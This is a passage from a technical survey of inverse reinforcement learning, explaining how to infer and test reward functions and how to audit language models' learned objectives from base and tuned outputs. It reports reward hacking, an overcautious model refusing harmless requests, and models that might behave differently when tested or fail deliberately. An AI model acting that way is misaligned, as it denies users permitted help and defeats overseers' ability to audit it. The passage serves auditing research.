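Kim and colleagues prove that a group of demonstrators can reveal which rewards make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. For every reward that makes the best policy look bad, the limit on at least one demonstrator's shortfall must help rule it out. This requires demonstrators who together cover the important parts of the task, and limits close to their actual shortfalls. The paper also constructs data sets on which its method succeeds while maximum-entropy IRL and a Bradley-Terry ranking method keep a fixed error, but these are chosen cases and do not show how often the difference matters.

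One experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits a reward to the demonstrators' shared mistakes. The researchers left out the ranking method because they said it performed worse and needed a strict order that these demonstrators did not have.

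They also tested a small language model on arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool correctly and made up its calls to the others. The learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from a reward that scores all answers the same.

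Even the tightest limits do not rule out the constant reward. Among the rewards that fit, Kim and colleagues pick one that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random. Like failed runs in other methods, the bad policy forces the reward to distinguish better behaviour from worse.

The main difficulty is finding the limits. Someone who knows that a robot falls short by at most 0.6 units of its reward already knows a good deal about that reward. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. But measuring performance requires some other standard of what is good, and a limit that is too tight excludes the true reward.

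### Looking inside the agent

An investigator may also be able to examine how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. Her call fits two explanations. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

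If Alice were a computer program, the investigator could read her code. A program that estimates its chance of winning from the cards, and calls when the chance is above half, is trying to win money. One that estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour, and calls when it is below half, is trying to lose to him. But this works only if the investigator can tell which part of the program represents the chance of winning. Helpful variable names identify that part in Alice's code, but the cells of a brain and the units of a neural network have no such labels.

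## Testing an inferred reward

The weights (2, 0.7, −1) put the robot's four runs in the manager's order, but they reward the robot for taking longer. An investigator who did not know the manager's weights would need a test to find this mistake. The main tests are to check the reward against comparisons kept out of training, see how it ranks a wider set of runs, measure its distance from another reward function, or train a new policy on it.

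### Comparisons kept out of training

The easiest test is to set aside some of the judge's comparisons before fitting, then count how many the inferred reward predicts correctly. This requires more comparisons from the same judge, but not knowledge of the true reward.

Noise in the manager's answers makes the score hard to interpret. If the manager follows the Bradley-Terry model and answers new questions about runs A to D, even the manager's own weights would correctly predict only about 84 per cent of the answers. The weights (2, 0.7, −1) give the same winner in every pair, so they would get the same score.

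A more serious problem is that held-out comparisons usually involve the same kinds of run as the training data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023) that such a test shows only that the reward is accurate on similar runs, whereas a policy trained on the reward will produce different ones. None of the runs A to D shows the robot dawdling on its way to a clean delivery, so comparing them cannot reveal that the learned reward favours dawdling.

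### Ranking a wider set of runs

Suppose that in a fifth run, E, the robot delivers the parcel in twelve steps and leaves the vase intact. The features of run E are (1, 1.2, 0).

| Run | Return under the manager's weights | Return under (2, 0.7, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| E | 1.8 | 2.84 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.42 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.7 |
| D | −1.4 | −0.72 |

The learned weights wrongly put E above A. To measure this kind of disagreement, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC). It applies a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, to a person's ranking of runs and the ranking implied by a reward function:

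TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for full agreement. The coefficient is 1 for the learned weights on runs A to D. With run E included, one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order, and the coefficient falls to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

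A score of 0.8 does not measure how much the reversed pair matters. The weights (3, −1, −0.5), which halve the penalty for a broken vase, reverse two pairs (E and B, and C and D) and score only 0.6. But a robot trained on them in this hallway would produce run A, as the manager wants, while a robot trained on the weights that score 0.8 would linger.

The person can also rank gambles between runs. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives a safe drive 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. They would then disagree with the reward on one of the six pairs that these four options form, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. The earlier choice between run B and an even chance of A or C would also show that the delivery robot's weights are wrong,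 without run E.

Like Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole runs, TAC is unaffected by potential shaping only if the runs have the same starting conditions. Its value also depends on which runs the investigator includes. Muslimani and colleagues recommend runs from agents partly trained on different rewards, so that the set contains varied behaviour. In their test environment, a four-by-four grid with food and water, TAC scores from 12 runs correlated strongly with scores from 1,200. In a racing game, however, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used up to 400 comparisons and found that TAC reliably predicted which rewards would train preferred agents only once the data set was large enough.

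Two small studies suggest that TAC helps people choose rewards. In the grid, 11 practitioners picked the reward that trained the better policy 65 per cent of the time without TAC and 93 per cent of the time with it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts if the practitioner had seen TAC scores, and in 20 per cent otherwise. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups had only five and six people.

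The 2026 study also turned TAC into a training loss. With noise-free comparisons, a reward minimises the idealised form of this loss if and only if it orders every training pair correctly. The weights (2, 0.7, −1) would therefore minimise it for runs A to D. After training on this loss, a high TAC on the training pairs would no longer be independent evidence for the reward.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, published in September 2026, uses TAC as its main test. Its method, EARS, uses language models to propose reward features, then learns their weights from comparisons of imagined runs. The researchers tested it on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, with two known true rewards for each. To calculate TAC, they ranked 500 real runs from each environment by the learned reward and by the true one, then compared the two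 rankings. For one of the insulin rewards, EARS had a TAC of 0.85 when a language model made the comparisons from a realistic description of the goals. A reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description had a TAC of 0.27.

The researchers chose TAC over retraining because training any policy in these environments takes a lot of compute and finding an optimal one is impractical. They also argue that TAC tests how a reward orders all the runs, while retraining tests only the runs it ranks highest. However, the 500 runs came from policies being trained on the true reward, so they might never show a flaw that only an agent trained on the learned reward would exploit.

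### Distance between rewards

An investigator who knows the true reward could also compare it directly with the inferred one. Subtracting one from the other does not work, because a reward and its double differ greatly in value but lead to the same behaviour. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs also lead to opposite behaviour, even though their values are close.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. The first step puts each reward into a standard form that removes potential shaping:

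C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. Raising the potential of state s lowers the reward for every move out of s, and so the average of those rewards, by the same amount. Subtracting that average therefore cancels the change. The next state's average likewise cancels the part of the shaping that comes from the next state's potential, and the last term removes any constant.

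The second step samples many moves and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying either reward by a positive number does not change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the damage from using the wrong reward. If R is the true reward and D is the distance, the best policy for the inferred reward falls short of the truly best policy by at most:

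16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is large if either policy often makes moves that are rare in the sample. The limit holds even in an environment with different transition probabilities, as long as the sample covers the moves that matter there.

One test of EPIC used five rewards for a maze where an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. One reward came from a network trained on true reward values, one from a network trained on comparisons, and two from AIRL, which learns from expert demonstrations. The researchers designed the fifth, Mirage, to fool the test. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

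| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | True return after retraining | Same, with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Trained on reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Trained on comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
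| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, those with a small distance from the true reward trained good policies, even after the researchers moved the wall. Mirage trained one of the worst policies, although its distance was almost zero when measured on the expert's moves, because the expert never went near the spot. Only the distance measured on the mixture of random and expert moves showed that Mirage was a poor reward.

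*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) used two sets of benchmark tasks to compare methods that repeatedly revise a reward. The rewards these methods produced were much closer to the reference reward than random ones were, but the correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark rank was only −0.08 on one set and +0.08 on the other. The choice of sample may help explain this result, because the distances were computed from the moves of a competent policy, the kind of narrow sample on which Mirage looked nearly perfect.

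Another weakness of EPIC is that its first step pairs states at random, so it may evaluate the learned reward on a robot's jump from the start of the hallway to the door. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward can be inaccurate on moves this unlike its training data.

The other weakness is that the theory assumes discounted runs that never end, where adding the same amount to every step's reward changes nothing important. The delivery robot's runs do end, so the investigator has to add a final state in which the robot stays and earns nothing. Without that state, and with the step reward applied to every step, the distance between the weights (3, −1, −1) and (3, 0.7, −1) would be exactly zero, even though the first would make the robot hurry and the second would make it linger.

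### What a small STARC distance guarantees

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also removes S′-redistribution, the shifting of reward between an action's possible outcomes. One version standardises a reward like this:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is now drawn from the actual outcomes of action a in state s, and V is the expected return of any fixed policy, such as acting at random. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and the V terms remove shaping. The method then divides each reward by its size, so that scale does not matter, and measures the distance between the results.

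Two rewards have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. With the gripper that slips at random, for example, a reward of 3 for a delivery and a reward of 3 for a drop have a distance of zero. The distance depends on the outcome probabilities, so the investigator has to recalculate it if an engineer repairs the gripper. EPIC does not use these probabilities, so it gives the two rewards a nonzero distance even before the repair.

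Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits the loss from any change of policy that the inferred reward approves. If the inferred reward rates the new policy at least as highly as the old one, then:

loss of true return ≤ U × (best possible true return − worst possible) × distance

U is a constant that depends on the environment and the version of STARC. If U times the distance is 1 or more, the guarantee is empty, since no change can lose more than the whole range of possible returns. There is also a lower limit on the worst loss, so a large distance means that some approved change would do substantial damage. EPIC's guarantee is weaker because it measures the loss against the size of the rewards. In an environment where the robot's choices make little difference to its return, a loss can be tiny compared with the rewards and still be most of the range.

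The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. Distance correlated with actual loss at 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates were much rougher for a simulated arm with continuous movements. A shaped copy of the true reward is at distance 0 from it, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates put the rewards in a sensible order but were too rough to certify that a reward was safe.

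### Training a new policy

Retraining can reveal runs that nobody thought to include in the other tests. Suppose the robot can spend up to 50 steps in the hallway. A robot trained on (2, 0.7, −1) would wait until the last step to deliver the parcel, which anyone watching would recognize as wrong. Its learned return would be 5.5 and its true return −2.0.

But retraining in one place can also make a wrong reward look right. The table includes a second hallway where going around the vase takes seven extra steps.

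| Test | Weights (2, 0.7, −1) | Weights (3, −1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs among runs A to D | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| TAC on runs A to E | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Retraining in the first hallway | Lingers | Produces run A |
| Retraining in the second hallway | Lingers | Breaks the vase |

The manager would accept a seven-step detour, which lowers the reward by 0.7, to avoid the penalty of 1 for breaking the vase. Under the second set of weights that penalty is only 0.5, so the robot drives through the vase. This mistake could not show up in the first hallway because the detour there was shorter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore treat agreement on the best action as their weakest measure of success, below agreement on how often a noisy agent would choose each action and agreement on the rewards themselves.

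A bad result is ambiguous too, because the training algorithm may have failed to optimise a good reward. That may be why the robot trained on PEBBLE's reward ran worse than the one trained on R4's, even though PEBBLE's reward was more accurate. Retraining should also start from scratch. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well, with true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards did very badly.

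### When nobody knows the true reward

EPIC and STARC compare an inferred reward with a second reward function, and judging a retrained policy also requires some standard. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, reasoning that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right. But methods that learn from the same runs can share a mistake, and several could wrongly infer that the manager likes long deliveries.

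If the goal is to learn the manager's reward, the manager can test the inferred reward by ranking more runs. An auditor of an unfamiliar robot can't use this test, because nobody knows how to rank runs by the robot's own objective. The auditor can check whether the inferred reward predicts what the robot does next, but a reward and its negative can yield identical predictions if each is paired with the right planner.

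Researchers can get around this by planting an objective. They might train ten robots on the manager's weights and ten on the dispatcher's, which leave out the vase, then ask investigators who don't know which is which to infer each robot's reward. Because the researchers know the answers, they can count how many of the dispatcher's robots the investigators identify and how often they mistake one of the manager's robots for one of the dispatcher's. Mirage is a simpler version, in which Gleave and colleagues planted the flaw in a reward function rather than in a trained agent. They knew where the flaw was, so they could show which samples of moves missed it.

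Such a test measures how well a method finds objectives of the planted kind in similarly trained systems. An objective that arises by accident could be harder to find, particularly if it affects behaviour only in situations that the investigators never see. The researchers also have to confirm that the system learned the planted objective, because training on a reward does not guarantee this, as the CoinRun agent showed. Before handing the dispatcher's robots to the investigators, the researchers could put a vase on the shortest route and check that the robots drive through it.

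## Auditing a language model's objective from paired outputs

A ranking of the robot's runs is evidence about the manager's reward, not the robot's. To learn what a trained system pursues, an auditor therefore needs evidence from the system itself.

Some recent audits of language models build preference pairs from two versions of the same model. They give the same prompt to a *base* model and to a *tuned* model, which developers made by training the base model further, and treat the tuned model's output as the preferred one. No person judges the pair, so the label records only which model wrote which output.

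Developers usually tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model on a reward model learned from people's comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did with their agents. An outside auditor usually cannot see that reward model, and even the developers may not know what the language model learned from it.

### What the labels measure

Suppose the delivery robot chooses whole runs, as a language model chooses whole outputs. It drops most of its parcels out of habit, not because its gripper is weak, so training can change this. The manager tunes it with the weights (3, −1, −1).

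Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Tuning then tries to maximise:

average reward − β × average of ln(tuned probability / base probability)

Both averages are over the tuned model's outputs. The second is called the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the policy that is optimal for this objective:

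tuned probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

This is the maximum-entropy formula again, except that each output starts from its probability under the base model and Z has a different value for each prompt. Rearranging it gives:

ln(tuned probability / base probability) = reward / β − ln Z

The table shows the result for the robot when β is 1.

| Run | Base robot | Tuned robot | Log-ratio | Manager's return |
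|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 53.2% | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| B | 10% | 29.2% | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 10.6% | −1.33 | −1.0 |
| D | 40% | 7.1% | −1.73 | −1.4 |

Every log-ratio is 0.33 below the manager's return, so the differences between runs are the same.

An auditor does not need to know these probabilities. Suppose the auditor has one run from each robot, an A and a C, and has to guess which robot produced which. The chance of getting A from the tuned robot and C from the base robot is 0.532 × 0.4 = 0.213. The chance of the reverse is 0.106 × 0.1 = 0.011. Run A therefore came from the tuned robot with a probability of 95 per cent. In general, if L is the log-ratio:

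P(i came from the tuned model) = exp(Lᵢ) / (exp(Lᵢ) + exp(Lⱼ))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with log-ratios in place of returns. The labels have the same frequencies as the manager's own judgements would, so the auditor can fit a reward to them in the usual way.

The formula for telling the models apart holds for any two models that can produce the same outputs. Reading the log-ratio as a reward requires the much stronger assumption that tuning reached the optimum of some reward with this penalty. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result means that an auditor must make some assumption of this sort, and here an assumption about training replaces the assumption of rationality.

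Suppose training stops after the robot learns to deliver most of its parcels but before it learns anything about the vase. It produces A and B in 40 per cent of runs each, and C and D in 10 per cent each. The log-ratios are 1.39 for A and B and −1.39 for C and D, which gives inferred weights of (2.77, 0, 0). These weights correctly describe what training changed, but they omit both the manager's dislike of broken vases and the fact that the tuned robot still breaks a vase in half its runs. The base robot broke vases equally often, so the habit cancels out of the log-ratios. Any goal that a language model acquired before tuning, and that tuning did not change, would cancel out in the same way.

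### An early attempt

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the reward behind language models tuned to be less toxic. They used two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) and a known toxicity classifier as the true reward. Their inferred reward was a linear layer on top of the base model's internal representation of a text. They trained it to score non-toxic texts above toxic ones, with a heavier penalty for pairs in the wrong order.

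The first experiment used sentences that needed only an adjective to complete them. The tuned model chose a known non-toxic adjective in 499 of 500 sentences. The inferred reward tended to score non-toxic sentences higher, but its rank correlation with the ground truth was only 0.40.

The paper reports that in the main experiments, the inferred rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. The test results in its appendix are lower. The smaller model's reward flagged half of the toxic comments and passed 99 per cent of the non-toxic ones, while the larger model's flagged 95 per cent and passed 74 per cent. Those figures work out at about 75 and 85 per cent accuracy.

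Even the higher figures provide little evidence about auditing. The training examples appear to have been comments that people had already labelled, which the researchers used as perfect demonstrations in place of a tuned model's own outputs. We would expect a classifier trained on such data to be able to classify comments.

The method failed on models whose tuning had barely changed their toxicity. The reward learned from the smaller model classified every test comment as non-toxic, and the one learned from the larger model caught only 18 per cent of the toxic comments. This is expected, because the log-ratio is zero when two models write the same things equally often. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such failures to detect bad tuning, which seems reasonable, but a failure doesn't show that the tuned model has no objective, since it may share one with its base model.

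They also trained new models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the chance of a toxic output on a standard set of prompts was 12.4 per cent before tuning, 6.7 per cent after tuning on the true reward and 6.2 per cent after tuning on the inferred one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent. The match is close for the larger model too, but tuning on the true reward had reduced its toxicity very little.

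The inferred reward was far from unique. Eight versions saved at different points in training all classified comments well, but some gave toxic text a large penalty while others gave non-toxic text a large bonus. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. An auditor, however, has to work out what all the rewards that fit have in common.

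### The Alignment Auditor

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by inferring a probability distribution over rewards. Several of its authors also co-wrote the earlier paper, and some of them co-wrote *Learning from Failures*.

The reward is a weighted sum of features, as it was for the robot, but here the features are the averaged numbers in a language model's internal representation of the output. Before seeing any pairs, the auditor assigns each weight a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on zero. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of the observed labels under any set of weights, and Bayes' theorem combines this with the initial distributions to produce a posterior distribution over the weights.

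Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight. They adjust the centres and widths to maximise:

average log-probability of the labels − KL divergence from the prior

The first term favors weights that explain the labels, and the second keeps the curves close to the prior unless the labels are evidence for moving them. Treating the weights as independent makes the calculation manageable but tends to make the curves too narrow when features are correlated, as short runs and broken vases were in the robot's data.

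The audit splits the pairs into five equal rounds. The posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next, and the auditor tracks the log-determinant of the covariance matrix. If the weights are independent, this is the sum of the logarithms of their variances, so it falls as their distributions narrow. If it rises, the new pairs may conflict with the earlier ones, or the model of the reward may be wrong.

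The team audited seven models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B. For toxicity, they tuned each model using a known toxicity classifier as the reward, then had the base and tuned versions continue the same prompts for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words). For helpfulness, the known reward was a helpfulness model. The table gives results for two of the Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that the inferred reward scores a randomly chosen good output above a randomly chosen bad one, with good and bad defined by the known reward.

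| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the tuned output scored higher | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUROC for single outputs | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant after five rounds | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

An accuracy of 75 per cent on pairs is better than it sounds, because the tuned and base models often write similar things and even the true log-ratio would make mistakes. For the fully tuned delivery robot, the true log-ratio would identify the right run in only about 83 per cent of pairs.

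The AUROC figures are more informative because they compare the reward with a standard that the audit did not use. They suggest that the audit recovered most of the toxicity reward but much less of the helpfulness reward. Toxicity often shows in a few words, but an answer's helpfulness depends on the question, and this reward scores the output without using the prompt.

Bou and colleagues also report that the pairwise probabilities were well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.053 for toxicity on the 1B model. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. A prediction on the wrong side of 50 per cent has a squared error of at least 0.25, so if a quarter of the predictions are wrong, the score can't be below about 0.062. The accuracy and the Brier score must therefore describe different predictions. A recalibration step between the two measurements could explain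 the discrepancy, but the calibration result is hard to interpret until the cause is known.

### What a narrow posterior shows

The team's main evidence that the rounds reduce ambiguity is a comparison on the 1B model. The log-determinant was −196 with one round and −897 with five. Accuracy on pairs was almost the same, at 76.0 and 75.2 per cent.

The drop of 701 is large partly because it is a sum over every weight. Llama-3.2-1B's internal representation has 2,048 dimensions, so if each dimension is one feature, the variance of a typical weight fell by about 29 per cent. The 8B model has a lower total but twice as many dimensions, so its weights are on average less tightly determined than the smaller model's.

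The cause of the drop is also unclear. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in five rounds or all at once. If both versions of the audit used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from the approximation or its training time. If the single-round version used fewer pairs, the extra narrowing is what more data would produce, whether or not the features were right.

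In the robot example, suppose the auditor measures deliveries and steps but has no feature for the vase. With unlimited pairs from the fully tuned robot and its base version, the Bradley-Terry fit gives weights of about +2.8 for delivery and +0.9 for steps. The auditor would wrongly conclude that training rewarded the robot for being slow. More pairs would narrow the posterior around these weights, because they explain the labels best when only these two features are available.

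Bou and colleagues also use the posterior to flag outputs where the inferred reward can't be trusted. They separate the uncertainty of an output that is borderline under every plausible reward from the uncertainty that arises when plausible rewards disagree about an output. Only the disagreement shows that the auditor needs more evidence.

To test this, they added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to pick out the affected outputs. The variance of the inferred reward distinguished these outputs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the average inferred reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for an ordinary toxicity score, which is close to guessing.

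This test is less demanding than it looks. With a linear reward and independent weights, the variance for an output is:

variance = Σ (variance of weight k) × (feature k)²

The team had standardised the features, so this formula mostly measures how far an output is from the average one. That probably explains the 0.989 correlation between the variance and a standard measure of distance from the training data. A simple test for unusual text might have found the keywords just as well, but the team did not include one among the three signals they compared. Also, no one had tuned the model to pursue the keywords. The experiment therefore shows that the audit can detect strange inputs, which is useful, but not that it can find a planted objective.

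### Retraining on the inferred reward

The strongest evidence for the audit comes from its last stage, in which Bou and colleagues tuned the base model again with the average inferred reward instead of the true one. When they used the reward from round 2 or later, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward, and training followed a similar course.

The model trained with the reward from round 1 learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments, such as one whole completion that read "Edit. And". Both of the original models had written fluent text, so the pairs contained little evidence that fragments were bad. Accuracy on pairs would have given little warning of this problem, because it differed little between the single-round and five-round audits.

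The later rewards avoided this problem, and the models retrained on them produced fluent, mostly on-topic completions. But retraining tests the reward only on the prompts the researchers chose. It also starts from the same base model, so the new model inherits any behavior that the pairs could not reveal.

### Telling models apart and ranking outputs

Beigi and colleagues replaced the linear reward with a neural network that also takes the prompt as input. They gave it one output from a tuned model and four from the base model, and trained it to pick out the tuned model's output. The constant Z cancels here too, since all five outputs answer the same prompt.

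They tuned Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models and compared the inferred rewards with the true ones. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives them all as at least 0.89. Unlike a small STARC distance, a high correlation doesn't limit the damage from using the wrong reward, so they also trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' outputs to those of the original tuned models 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no overall preference.

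They then looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal representations into simpler features, to split each inferred reward into a sum of contributions from those features. The researchers flagged features that contributed unusually large amounts to the reward in known examples of hacking. These included features for restating the question's content and adding needless caveats in a model that had learned to write long answers, and for stock refusals in an overcautious model.

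Retraining the overcautious model with a penalty on the flagged features cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, without reducing its refusals of harmful ones. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the inferred reward changed the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

But the method used labelled examples to find the features, and Beigi and colleagues estimate that an auditor needs about 100 to 500 of them. They acknowledge that this requires knowing in advance what the hacking looks like. An auditor searching for an unknown objective would have no such examples.

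A classifier that can tell two models' outputs apart does not necessarily rank either model's outputs well. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) trained classifiers to distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS-20B's using eight features, such as length, topic and helpfulness. On new prompts, the classifiers' AUROC was 0.83 for answers aimed at adults and 0.91 for answers aimed at children. When the classifiers were used to pick the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, another language model preferred the pick to a random answer only 54 and 63 per cent of the time, respectively, excluding ties.

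Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 answers may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. Their result also shows that a classifier's accuracy does not establish that it has learned a reward. The classifiers could tell GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B apart, but GPT-5.1 is not a tuned version of GPT-OSS-20B, so the derivation gives no reason to interpret the log-ratio between them as a reward.

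### A known reward and a cooperative model

All these audits looked for a reward that the researchers had chosen themselves. This let them check the answer, but it also made the audits easier, because they knew that a reward with a KL penalty had produced the tuned model and they chose prompts on which that reward mattered. Toxicity is also an easy target, since a classifier can recognise it from a single short output. The limitations Bou and colleagues list include their use of a linear reward, small to mid-sized models, and a classifier as the true reward.

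A model that behaves differently when tested would be harder to audit, because the pairs show only what the two models do on the auditor's prompts. If the delivery robot avoided the vase only when the manager was in the hallway, the auditor would infer a penalty for broken vases from pairs of supervised runs, and the posterior would narrow around that penalty. To find the mistake, the auditor would have to suspect that supervision mattered and then collect pairs from unsupervised runs.

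*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that in any purely behavioural test, a system with the wrong goal could behave well, or deliberately fail, when that served its goal. It also points out that a system may fail because it lacks the ability, which is the problem of the robot with the weak gripper.

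### Agents that take many steps

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a paired-output audit of a language model that acts over many steps, such as one that uses tools or controls a computer. The log-ratio must be interpreted differently for such agents.

For a run with many steps, the log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of the agent's actions. The environment's contribution cancels because both agents act in the same environment, so the log-ratio, like regret, measures the agent's choices rather than its luck. Suppose a robot delivers a parcel in one run and drops it in another because its gripper slips at random on the last step. If the robot chose the same actions in both runs, their log-ratios are the same. An auditor who mistook the log-ratio for the run's return would conclude that the robot had no preference between delivering the parcel and dropping it.

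The closest studies address other problems. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) learns a reward from ranked runs of language-model agents using T-REX's loss, then uses that reward to find a better policy. Because the reward reflects the standard used to rank the runs, learning it does not audit the agents. Kim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment used runs with up to five tool calls, but the researchers constructed the mistakes themselves.

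Arghal and colleagues had an agent, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grids one square at a time towards a goal named in its instructions. In some grids, they placed a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. An auditor who fitted a reward to these runs might conclude that the agent valued keys. But the agent could equally have had a habit of treating keys as useful, since it needed one to open a door in other grids.

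The team therefore also trained small networks, called probes, to read the agent's position and planned moves, and the goal's position, from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with it. Probing can help distinguish a mistake about where the goal is from a preference for going elsewhere. But researchers need to know what to look for, which is easier in a grid with one stated goal than in a model whose goal is unknown.

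*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compares a trained model's choices with four known decision rules to find the closest match, rather than inferring a reward. The researchers trained models on different objectives, including one that rewarded only the final outcome and one that rewarded immediate progress. They then measured how far each model's choices were from each rule, such as planning all the way to the end or taking the most informative step. The closest rule changed with the training objective.

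A paired-output audit of an agent could use the same design. Researchers could plant different objectives in several copies of an agent, compare each copy with the base agent, and check whether the inferred reward changes with the objective. The tasks would have to be hard enough that the best action depends on the objective.

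## Learning from the pairs an inferred reward gets wrong

The toxicity reward that Bou and colleagues inferred ranked about a quarter of the pairs incorrectly, scoring the base model's output above the tuned model's. An auditor could attribute these errors to chance, or treat them as evidence that the reward is wrong and train harder on those pairs. *Learning from Failures*, by Patel, Bou and colleagues, takes the second approach and introduces failure-aware IRL.

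A "failure" here is a pair of runs that the inferred reward misorders or scores almost equally. If the manager ranks run B above run C but the inferred reward gives them nearly the same return, the pair is a failure, even though B delivered the parcel. Two perfect deliveries can also form a failure. IRLF, the method of Shiarlis and colleagues, learns from a different kind of failure, runs in which an agent behaved badly, so "flagged pair" is a less confusing name for the pairs described here.

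### How the method works

The data are again paired outputs, with the tuned model's treated as the better one. The *margin* of a pair, Δ, is the inferred reward of the better output minus that of the worse one. The reward is a sum of two parts, or *heads*:

R(output) = R_base(output) + R_correction(output)

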